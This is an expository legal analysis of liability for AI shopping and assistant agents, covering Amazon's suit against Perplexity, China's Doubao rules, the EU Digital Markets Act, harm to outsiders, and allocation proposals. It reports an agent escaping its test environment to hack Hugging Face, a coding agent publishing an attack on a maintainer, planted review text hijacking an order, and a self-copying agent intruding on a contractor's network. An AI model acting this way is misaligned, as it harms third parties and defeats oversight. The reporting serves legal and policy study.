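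The 1986 law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person or a company. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or part of one. The judges held that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person". They concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers with the help of this tool, and that Perplexity does not enter them by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

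The route through the user's computer decided the case. The word "tool" alone doesn't support the conclusion, because both the user and Perplexity direct the assistant. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They reasoned that if Perplexity had broken the law, its users might be criminals too for helping it enter, and that Congress was unlikely to have intended that.

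The California claim failed for the same reason. The judges held that the user was the person who accessed the site or caused the access, even though the law covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed and Perplexity's instructions might seem to fit that description.

The judges were also unconvinced that Amazon would suffer serious harm without an injunction. Amazon had argued that the assistant might miss the best price or product, but the judges thought users would blame the assistant, because they had chosen to use it. This point concerned Amazon's reputation and did not decide who must pay for a bad purchase. A shop could still cite it in version A of the grocery order, where the assistant spends $214 against an $80 limit.

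### The earlier Facebook case

Amazon's strongest precedent was Facebook v. Power Ventures, which the same court decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a site that let people manage several social networks in one place. Its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and as part of a promotion it sent messages to their friends through Facebook. Facebook demanded that it stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power Ventures switched to new ones. The court held that once Facebook had refused, the users' permission was no longer enough to authorize Power Ventures' access.

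The judges in 2016 used a comparison much like Judge Tung's. A man lends a friend the key to his safe deposit box, but the friend brings a shotgun to the bank, which throws him out. The owner of the box cannot overrule the bank, because the bank owns the building.

That reasoning seems to suit Amazon well, since Amazon had refused Perplexity just as clearly. The court distinguished the two cases by who accessed the site. Power Ventures had caused the messages itself, and the 2016 judges had mostly discussed permission and more or less assumed access. The court also considered Meta v. BrandTotal (2022), about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. Comet's assistant does more than that, but as in BrandTotal, the company's servers did not contact the website.

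The result makes the law depend on how a company builds its product. Suppose one assistant taps through the grocer's website on the user's laptop, and another does it on a remote computer that its maker runs. The user gives both the same instruction, and the grocer receives the same order. The first assistant's maker is probably safe from the anti-hacking law, while the second's may not be. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit. This may reduce a maker's legal risk, but it does not make the $214 order less likely.

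### What remains open

The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and a footnote preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms with its users. Cooley adds that even under the anti-hacking law, the result could be different for an assistant with more autonomy or one whose maker exercised more control. The decision concerned only a preliminary injunction, so the final judgment could differ.

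A contract claim can succeed where a hacking claim fails. The data company hiQ won a well-known appeal against LinkedIn over collecting public profiles (Ropes & Gray, 2026). But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. However, hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's terms itself, and Amazon may find it harder to show that terms addressed to shoppers bind Perplexity.

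Amazon could instead claim that Perplexity deliberately induced customers to break their agreements, which is a tort in California. It could also claim trespass to chattels, meaning interference with someone's property. But since Intel v. Hamidi (2003), a claimant in California has had to show that the intrusion damaged or impaired its computer system, and one more customer shopping on the site does neither.

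In August, Amazon asked for a new hearing before eleven judges. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case went back to the lower court.

On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint there. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that the activity of its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can show that those servers do contact its store, the August decision loses its main factual basis.

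By then Amazon was also blocking Muse, an AI assistant that Meta had just launched. People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use saved passwords without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

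An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping assistants to food delivery apps, which Amazon says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That principle is reasonable, but Amazon has not always followed it. Its own assistant buys from other companies' websites, and in January 2026 small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products for this feature without asking first. Amazon replied that they could opt out.

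### Does the decision make users responsible?

If the user is the one who enters the site, the user may also be the one who breaks its rules. *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, makes this point about Amazon's conditions of use. Their provisions on agents apply to users who deploy or allow an agent, so any breach would be the user's.

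The legal scholar Eric Goldman, commenting on a post by the lawyer McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asked whether Amazon could now bring hacking or other claims against Perplexity's users. A hacking claim looks weak, because the judges had relied on the danger of turning ordinary users into criminals, and since Van Buren it has been hard to base such a claim on a breach of website terms. A contract claim is more plausible, but one shopper causes Amazon almost no loss. Amazon is more likely to close the account, which could still hurt a customer with a large digital library or a pending refund.

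Goldman worries that if every site can enforce its own ban on assistants against users, people will have to check each service's terms before letting an assistant use it. He also acknowledges that Amazon had stated its wishes plainly and that site owners need some power to keep out hostile visitors.

Amazon answered that the user often doesn't choose the site. In its request for a new hearing, described in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, it gave the example of a user who says only "order paper towels". Perplexity's system then picks Amazon, presents the stored login and clicks through the secured pages, so in Amazon's view Perplexity has made all the decisions.

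This is a good objection to calling the visit entirely the user's. It applies equally to a shopper who asks for "my usual groceries" and has two grocery apps. But Amazon overstates it, since the user saved the Amazon login in the browser and turned the assistant on. The user and the assistant both contributed to the visit, and a statute based on who entered a computer leaves little room for that answer. The digital rights group EFF, which welcomed the decision, holds that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. Wu (2026) has argued for a presumption that assistants like Comet's are authorised. Either view would settle whether the assistant may enter, but not who pays if it buys the wrong thing.

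Courts have faced similar questions with older technology. Goldman mentions the Cablevision case, in which a court held that customers of a remote video recorder made the copies because they pressed the button. In a 2007 case, by contrast, Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. Goldman suggests that courts may draw a line at some level of involvement beyond which the software company becomes the legally relevant actor, but nobody yet knows where that line is.

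In version A, the assistant's maker will no doubt cite the August decision and say that the user did the shopping. Contract law had mostly reached that result already, because it treats an electronic agent's order as the user's own. But the decision settles very little between the user and the maker, because a user can accept that the visit to the shop was their own and still claim that the assistant was badly designed. Similarly, a car's manufacturer answers for faulty brakes even though the driver took the car onto the road.

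### China: ask the user and ask the app

ByteDance released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant in December 2025, on a phone made by ZTE. The assistant had a system-level permission to simulate taps, which ordinary apps cannot get. Within days, users reported that WeChat had logged them out or warned of an abnormal environment. Taobao, Alipay and several banking apps also resisted the assistant. ByteDance switched off the assistant's control of WeChat, then restricted its use in financial apps, some games and apps that pay people for being active.

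Chinese app companies have firmer legal support than Amazon. In a 2016 case between the social network Weibo and Maimai, a networking app, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court required three permissions before one company takes users' data from another through an open connection. The user must allow the platform to share the data, the platform must agree, and the user must then allow the other company to use it. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, also forbids businesses from bypassing technical protections to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. An assistant that reads another app's screen may not clearly fall under either rule, but a Chinese court that followed the 2016 approach would not treat the user's permission as enough.

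The consumer version of Doubao, released in September 2026, comes with a protocol for asking apps' permission, and 151 apps declined. Amazon had to send letters, put up technical blocks and finally sue to communicate its refusal. A standard procedure also produces evidence of each provider's answer. If ByteDance operated an app whose provider had declined, it could hardly argue that it had misunderstood. A provider that agreed has at least accepted that a machine may be using its buttons, and would find it harder to call an assistant's order an unexpected intrusion.

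The protocol does not specify who pays for a wrong order. China's E-Commerce Law attributes a contract made through an automated system to the party that uses it, so a grocery order would probably bind the shopper, much as in the United States. The same law makes the payment provider bear the loss from an unauthorised electronic payment unless it proves that the customer was at fault. That rule might help the shopper in version C, where planted text diverts the order, but in version A the provider would argue that the shopper had authorised the assistant to pay.

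The phone maker has duties of its own. Every phone sold in China, including AI phones, needs a network access licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Since 2023, regulators have also applied the principle that whoever preinstalls an app is responsible for it. More recent reports describe rules specifically for preinstalled agents. If regulators apply the older principle to these agents, a phone maker could not avoid its regulatory duties by pointing out that another company built the assistant. ZTE, for example, would have to answer to the regulator for ByteDance's software, but an injured customer would still need a legal claim against one of the two companies.

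| Party | What Chinese rules and ByteDance's protocol place on it |
|---|---|
| The user | Must give permission, and is probably bound by the assistant's order |
| ByteDance, the assistant maker | Needs the app's agreement as well as the user's, and risks an unfair competition claim if it gets around a block |
| The phone maker | Needs a licence for the phone, and is responsible to regulators for what it preinstalls |
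| The app provider | May decline, and stays responsible for its own service |
| The payment provider | Bears unauthorised payments unless it proves that the customer was at fault |

### The European Union: opening the phone

The EU's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, applies to very large platforms that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", including Apple for the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems and Google for Android. Article 6(7) requires them to give other companies free and effective access to the same hardware and software features that their own services use. If Siri or Gemini can read the screen or call an app's functions, a rival assistant can ask for the same ability. Gatekeepers may take measures to protect the integrity of their systems, but must justify them as "strictly necessary and proportionate". The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its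 worldwide turnover for a breach, and up to 20% for repeated breaches.

The Act does not give assistants a right to use every app. Amazon is a gatekeeper for its marketplace, but the duty in Article 6(7) covers operating systems and virtual assistants, so Perplexity could not rely on it to get Comet into Amazon's store. A European shop can generally keep assistants out by contract. In Ryanair v PR Aviation (2015), the EU's Court of Justice allowed the airline to limit by contract how a price comparison site used its flight data, because the database lacked special legal protection. Apple could therefore have to allow a rival assistant on the phone, while the same grocer could still block it from the checkout.

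The Commission has addressed the details company by company. In March 2025 it told Apple which iPhone features it must open to other makers' devices, such as watches and headphones, and how it must handle developers' requests for access. Apple challenged the decision in court. In January 2026 the Commission opened a proceeding to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses, and planned to finish within six months. This directly affects assistants, because the features a rival would want most are reading the screen and acting in other apps.

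Apple's decision not to launch the new Siri on iPhones and iPads in the EU fits this pattern. Mac users there do get it, and the Commission has designated iOS and iPadOS but not macOS. Apple also held back its first AI features in the EU in 2024, saying that the Act's interoperability rules could force it to compromise privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took that as an admission that the features would disable competition. Apple's security concern is real, because Siri can see messages, photos and payments, and an untrustworthy rival with the same access could do great damage. Apple also has an obvious commercial interest in keeping rivals from getting that access.

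### If a company must admit the assistant, should it pay for the harm?

The Act contains no rule on who compensates a user when a rival assistant makes a mistake. Suppose the law forces Apple to let another company's assistant use the iPhone's screen, and the assistant mistakenly buys €214 of groceries. Apple could fairly object to paying, because it did not choose the assistant, train it or profit from the sale. European product liability law already takes some account of this, since a manufacturer is not responsible for another company's component just for making the connection technically possible.

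The argument doesn't excuse Apple from everything, though, because Apple would still decide how the permission screen looks, whether the phone asks before a payment, and what records the phone keeps. The Act allows necessary protections, so if Apple left out one it could have justified, it could not blame the EU. Apple's case would be much stronger if the Commission had refused to allow a particular protection.

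European payment law handles forced admission sensibly. The 2015 directive requires banks to let licensed companies start payments from a customer's account when the customer asks. If such a payment turns out to be unauthorised, the bank still refunds the customer. If the company that started the payment was responsible, it must reimburse the bank. These companies must also carry insurance or a comparable guarantee. The Digital Markets Act has neither a licence for assistants nor a rule on reimbursement, so Apple would have much less protection than a bank.

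Amazon provided the best argument for holding companies responsible if they can refuse an assistant. In its petition for a new hearing, it told the court that website owners are entitled, and "best positioned", to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex (2026). If so, a customer could argue that a shop that admits an assistant ought to check it first.

American courts have rarely gone that far. In Diep v. Apple (2024), people lost money through a fake cryptocurrency app they had downloaded from Apple's App Store. Apple reviews every app there and can reject any of them. The Ninth Circuit still held that Section 230, which protects websites from liability for other people's content, barred the claims that Apple had failed to vet the app properly. Section 230 did not bar the claims about Apple's own statements on safety, but those failed because the plaintiffs had not set them out in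 enough detail.

By contrast, in Bolger v. Amazon (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that caught fire after another company sold it on Amazon's marketplace. Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it in its own packaging. Because Amazon had done far more than fail to exclude a seller, the case supports liability for taking part in a sale rather than for having the power to refuse one.

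A general duty to check would also make a shop liable for every assistant it admitted, so its cheapest option would be to admit none, or only its own. Small assistant makers would suffer first, and a company like Amazon would gain a respectable reason to shut out its competitors. Removing the duty entirely would be no better, because a grocer that lets software reach its payment function has invited the risk and can easily ask for a confirmation.

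It makes more sense for the duty to depend on what the shop can see and control. A shop that offers a declared action knows that machines will call it and can limit what they do. If an assistant instead controls the screen and hides its identity, the shop can do neither, so the assistant's maker should not be able to complain that the shop failed to check.

| | The shop offers a declared action | The shop has refused, but the assistant comes in through screen control |
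|---|---|---|
| Version A: $214 against an $80 limit | The order binds the user. The shop is open to criticism if it charges the card without a confirmation. | The order probably still binds the user, because the shop saw an ordinary login. The maker's concealment helps the user argue that the maker was careless. |
| Version B: the app gives a wrong price | The shop stands behind the price it sent. | The shop still answers for the price on its own page, but may try to cancel because the user broke its terms. |
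| Version C: planted text in a review | The user can ask why the shop passed strangers' text to an assistant without marking it. | The shop can say that it never agreed to make its reviews safe for software. The maker sent its assistant into a site that had warned it off. |

The right-hand column describes cases where the assistant's maker has been told about the refusal. Amazon could prove this because it had sent a formal letter, and ByteDance's protocol would create a similar record. A small grocer's refusal may be only a sentence in its terms that nobody at the maker has read. The maker would then have a better excuse, unless a court decided that a company that sends software into thousands of shops should check their terms for refusals.

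## Who answers when the harm falls on an outsider?

An outsider harmed by someone else's assistant has no contract to sue on and no bank charge to dispute, so any claim has to come from tort or privacy law. In version E of the grocery order, the assistant sends a neighbour's private details to a courier firm. Suppose the user will be out that evening, and the assistant finds an old message in which the neighbour offers to take in deliveries, gives her gate code and mentions that she is at home after an operation. The assistant books a courier and pastes the whole message into the notes for the driver.

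Unlike the user, the neighbour never accepted the assistant maker's terms, so the $100 cap, the arbitration clause and the clause making users responsible for their agents do not bind her. She can sue the user, the maker or both. In most cases, though, she will have to prove that one of them was careless and that her loss is of a kind the law compensates.

### Was the user careless?

Under California's general rule, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Ordinary care depends largely on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. A user who asks the assistant for groceries would not normally expect it to send a courier a quote from a neighbour's message. The neighbour has a better case against the user if the assistant did something similar last month, or if the user gave it access to every message and switched off its confirmations.

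An injured outsider can also use the maker's warnings, such as Google's about Gemini, as some evidence that the user knew of the risk. A warning written to protect the maker from claims by the user can therefore help an outsider sue that user. But these warnings only tell users that the assistant can make mistakes, and if knowing that were enough to make someone careless, nearly every user of an assistant would be careless.

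Yao discusses a software maintainer who reported in February 2026 that an AI coding agent had published a personal attack on them after its code was rejected. The person running the agent had reportedly let it find bugs, propose changes, answer comments and write blog posts with minimal instructions, and had not read the post before it appeared. Yao thinks this person's liability depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. Anyone who lets software publish unread posts about real people can foresee this kind of harm much more easily than the grocery shopper can.

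### Was the maker careless?

A manufacturer's duty of care has extended beyond its own customers since MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co. (1916), in which New York's highest court allowed a driver to sue a carmaker even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Courts later extended the protection to bystanders. When an assistant reads a user's messages and writes to strangers, the people mentioned in those messages are the obvious bystanders. A neighbour whose health details the assistant shared with a courier could point to simple precautions, such as sending only an address and a phone number, or asking the user before sharing anything about someone's health.

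The maker would reply that nobody could have predicted this particular mistake. The strength of that defense depends on how specific the prediction has to be. Some scholars argue that it is enough if the type of failure was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but thinks it does little to divide the blame when several parties contributed.

The neighbour's biggest problem may be the kind of loss she suffered. Negligence law mainly compensates physical injury and damage to property, and strict liability for defects has much the same limit. If she is only embarrassed, she will usually recover nothing in the United States, even if she proves that the maker was careless. If a driver uses the gate code to steal her bicycle, she has lost property. The defendants would blame the thief, but another person's crime does not end their liability if the risk of that crime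 is what made their conduct careless, and theft is the main reason not to hand out a gate code.

### Can anyone be liable for the software's own mistake?

Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong. An employer has to compensate people whom an employee carelessly harms at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the user employed a housekeeper who showed the message to the courier, the neighbour might be able to claim from the user on this basis.

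American law, however, treats a program as a tool, so the user isn't liable for its carelessness as they might be for an employee's or agent's. The neighbour has to show that a person or a company was at fault. The shop in version A has an easier claim, because it can hold the user to the $214 order without showing that anyone was careless.

Yao would adapt the old categories. Someone who hires an independent contractor chooses the result, leaves the method to the contractor, and is generally not liable for the contractor's carelessness. A user who asks for a result is in a similar position, so if the assistant picks a harmful method, Yao would hold the company that built or deployed it responsible. If the assistant abandons the user's goal altogether, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", who has left the job for their own purposes. The user would then owe nothing, and the developer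 would be strictly liable for a defective design. Version E looks like a case of a harmful method, because booking a courier was a way to make the delivery.

The victim of a careless contractor can sue the contractor, but nobody can sue the software, so the comparison doesn't explain why the developer should take its place. Yao argues that the developer should because it decided which actions the assistant could take without asking. That is an argument about careless design, which the neighbour could already make in an ordinary negligence claim.

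### A supplier as its customer's agent

Unlike a program, a company can be a legal agent, and Mobley v. Workday shows how this can expose an AI supplier to claims from people who never chose to deal with it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination, although it was not the employer for any of those jobs.

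American discrimination statutes define an employer to include the employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency but let him argue that it was an agent. He had alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, which goes beyond mechanically applying the employers' criteria. If so, the employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. She wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

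In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age discrimination claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and neither ruling decided the question. The case does not appear to have reached trial.

The neighbour cannot use the decision directly, because it depends on the wording of the discrimination statutes. Its reasoning still matters to assistant makers, since an assistant that chooses a courier and writes the note also does more than apply the user's criteria. The appeals court in the Perplexity case treated the assistant as the user's tool, but the court was interpreting a hacking statute. The same company could therefore be a toolmaker under one law and its customer's agent under another.

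### Blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). So neither the grocery shopper nor the assistant's maker could defend against the neighbour's claim by saying that the assistant did it on its own.

The legislature was guarding against a future problem. No defendant was known to have won with this argument, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill. Its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's defence of its chatbot. It also notes that claimants still have to prove every part of their case.

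Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would keep out any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text addresses this by letting defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. A maker may not argue that "the assistant did this by itself", but it may argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the assistant did. Judges will find it difficult to separate these arguments because a maker would use much the same evidence for both. The user and the maker may also continue to blame each other.

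Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, took a similar position in September 2026 when he warned AI companies that accountability for "rogue" AI lies with its human operators, not the tools (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes this as a refusal to treat agents as independent actors. In version E, "operator" could mean either the user who asked for the groceries or the company whose software carried out the request.

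Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that Ferguson had been more cautious two years earlier. When the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, Ferguson dissented. He argued that an unfair practice requires proof of substantial injury that people could not avoid, and that punishing the developer of a multipurpose tool for what others might do with it stretched the agency's powers. His two positions are compatible if he distinguishes customers who misuse a tool from a tool that does something nobody asked for. Version E is the second case, and the neighbour could not have avoided the harm. But the FTC Act gives individuals no right to sue, so she could only complain to the agency and hope that it acted.

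### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a case that may test what an AI developer owes to outsiders. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the incident itself, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the incident allegedly involved 700 agents and 17,600 actions over two and a half days.

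No customer was involved in the attack on Hugging Face, so there is no user to share the blame. California Attorney General Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He does not need to show that OpenAI could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. If the courts accept this, the neighbour could also argue that a maker should have foreseen leaks of private information, even if it could not have foreseen hers.

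OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out the company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. His first point would be a weak defence to a negligence claim, because a problem that every lab knows about is foreseeable. American courts have also held since The T.J. Hooper (1932), a case about tugboats without radios, that a whole industry can be careless.

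Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition law and for public nuisance, not for negligence. The first claim is that OpenAI misled people about its safety measures. Public nuisance covers conditions that harm a whole community. A California appeals court accepted a public nuisance claim in 2017 against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one against an opioid maker in 2021. OpenAI could argue that a single intrusion, now over, is not a continuing danger to the public. Bonta alleges that other attacks occurred, and that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

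The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, civil penalties, and the profits from the practices it calls risky. None of this would automatically compensate Hugging Face, which would need its own claim to recover its cleanup costs. A win for Bonta would show that a state can act against a developer on behalf of outsiders, but it would not settle whether those outsiders can collect damages.

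Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If that is right, a neighbour without subpoena powers can expect to learn very little.

### The draft SAFE AI Act

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt American law covers rogue agents. Hacking law generally punishes intentional access, so when an agent breaks in without instructions, it may be impossible to find a person who intended it. Zweifel-Keegan likewise thinks that criminal hacking laws may not reach as far as consumer protection law. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For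 Rogue Hacks* reports that some senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced AI.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Under such a clause, OpenAI could not defeat a claim from Hugging Face by showing that nobody had meant to attack the company. The clause would not help the user in version A, who is not a third party.

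The neighbour's position would depend largely on whether she still had to prove carelessness and on who counts as the developer. Negligence law already covers unintended harm, so the clause would add much more if she did not have to prove carelessness. If the assistant maker licensed its model, her claim might be against the model provider, which never decided that the assistant could read the user's messages. The draft would leave stronger state laws in place, so AB 316 would probably survive. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

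### Privacy law and the controller

The neighbour's position is much better in the EU, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects her whether or not she has a contract with anyone. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the person or company that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The roles in version E would probably be these:

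| Party | Likely role | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Outside the GDPR, or a controller if the errand was for a business | The regulation exempts purely personal and household activity |
| The assistant maker | Controller, at least for data it uses for its own purposes | It designed how the assistant reads messages and decides what to pass on |
| The model provider | Processor, or a controller if it keeps the data to train its models | It normally runs the model for the assistant maker |
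| The courier firm | Controller of its delivery records | It decides what to keep and for how long |

The household exemption protects the user but not the maker of the assistant, which supplies the means of processing. The maker could argue that it only carried out the user's wishes, as a processor would. That argument is harder to make when the user is exempt, because the maker would then be a processor without a controller. It is more convincing when a business uses the assistant, since the business is normally the controller. Under Article 28, however, a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing for itself counts as a controller. It is unclear whether the maker has "decided" anything when its assistant departs from the business's instructions on its own.

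Information about the neighbour's operation is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than ordinary personal data. She can complain to a national data protection authority free of charge, or sue for compensation, including for distress. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that a breach of the rules alone does not entitle someone to compensation, but that the harm does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. A controller that broke the rules avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the harm.

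The United States has no general federal equivalent. The tort of publicising private facts usually requires disclosure to the public, so a note to one courier firm would not qualify. California's privacy act lets individuals sue mainly over certain data breaches. In version E, a neighbour in Berlin may therefore have a claim for distress, but a neighbour in Boston probably won't have one unless something worse happens.

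### Finding out who acted

Before she can use any of these rights, the neighbour has to find out what happened. She may first learn of it when a driver asks how she is recovering. In the EU she can ask the courier firm where it got the information, and it must tell her whatever it knows about the source. That will probably lead to the user's account. The user can tell her which assistant was involved, if they know. The assistant maker must then answer a similar request, but it may have kept no record of the conversation or be unable to find her in it.

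An American neighbour usually has no such right against the courier firm. She can ask, or sue and demand documents. California lets people sue defendants whose names they do not yet know, and Bonta's complaint names "Does 1-100" alongside OpenAI. But suing over a delivery note would cost her far more than she could recover.

Responsibility will get harder to assign as assistants call on other assistants. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a man who agrees when his assistant offers to speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Every company denies responsibility, and some of the models no longer exist.

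The three scholars distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects each action to a human, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identification tells one AI agent from another, so that the law can penalise the right one. For both, they propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its actions would have legal effect only if they carried its digital certificate, which could be traced to the owners. They argue that the AIs running an A-corp would have a reason to avoid harmful acts if those acts cost it money. They also think companies would not adopt the system widely enough without a legal mandate.

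In version E, a certificate on the courier booking would tell the neighbour whom to contact. Thin identification would be enough for that, and the thick kind matters more for agents that run for months with little supervision. A familiar risk with the A-corp is that its owners might put very little money in it. The owners could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but the neighbour would then have to prove fault again.

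Knowing who is responsible still does not give her a way to complain. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined what 63 public documents about AI agents, released since 2020, revealed about controls at seven stages of an action, from the permission behind it to the chance to challenge it. Forty-six were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Tool use was clearly visible in 40 documents and the monitoring of actions in 37. Only two clearly showed a way to undo or repair an action, and only one clearly showed a way to challenge it.

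Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that were rich in technical detail, so the sample does not represent all AI agents. They also looked only at public documents, which may leave out complaint procedures that companies have. But a procedure that outsiders can't find is of little use to a neighbour. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected person may need to know only which action involved them, on what authority it was taken, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected. The courier's delivery note, which included the neighbour's gate code and mentioned her operation, could have included this information too.

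## How should responsibility be divided?

Most small losses from an assistant's mistakes now fall on the user. This follows from older rules on contracts, payments and defective products, and no legislature chose it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes more broadly that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability for AI agents' failures. Proposals for doing so differ mainly in whom they would hold liable first.

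### The main proposals

Some would hold the user responsible, because the user chose to delegate. Many banks take roughly this position, and Burgess supports it with what he calls the Downstream Principle. It holds that each party in a chain decides whether to accept what the previous party offers, much as the catcher of a ball decides whether to catch it. The assistant does not have to act on the model's reply, and the user does not have to use the assistant, so the final responsibility lies with the user. Burgess accepts that the balance might shift if a company ran its agents under negligent policies. The principle fits version A of the grocery order badly, because a user who set an $80 limit never had a chance to refuse the $214 basket.

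Others would hold the assistant's maker responsible. The maker controls how the assistant behaves and when it asks for approval, sees errors across millions of orders, and can cover losses through insurance or higher prices. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes scholars who would use product liability or the law of unjust enrichment, under which courts could take away profits that a company made unfairly at other people's expense. These scholars want to give companies a financial reason to design safer products. The usual objection is that the maker would also pay for errors caused by vague requests or by false data from other companies' apps.

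A middle position holds each party responsible for what it controls. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes examining the developer's design choices and what the user knew about the system's risks. If a user deliberately bypassed sound safeguards, the developer could be cleared of liability. Colorado has adopted a version of this approach for lawsuits under its antidiscrimination law in which an automated system materially influenced an important decision. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains that developers and the companies using the system share fault in these cases according to how much each contributed.

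The remaining approach is to pool the losses. An insurer or card network pays the user and recovers the cost through premiums or fees, as American Express has promised to do for some assistants' mistakes. The user gets the money without proving whose fault it was, but everyone in the pool helps pay for the worst assistant's errors.

### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi offered a way to choose among such rules. He argued that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One method is to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost, even if that party did nothing wrong. That party then has a reason to prevent the accidents that are worth preventing and to accept the rest.

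In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff turned the idea into a test for courts. The judge decides which party was better placed to work out whether a precaution was worth its cost and act on the answer, and doesn't have to work that out directly. When a spending limit is breached, that party is usually the assistant maker, because it can measure how often its software overspends and what a check would cost, while the shopper knows neither.

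### An example with 10,000 orders

Suppose shoppers place 10,000 orders through an assistant. One in a hundred goes wrong and costs $60, so the losses come to $6,000 if nobody does anything. Three safeguards are available:

- The maker can check each order against the request. This costs $1,000 and stops 70% of errors.
- The app can add a confirmation step, which costs $500 and stops 50%.
- Users can review every order carefully. This takes $2,500 worth of their time and stops 80%.

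These numbers are invented. The example assumes the safeguards work independently, so the app's step catches half of whatever the maker's check misses.

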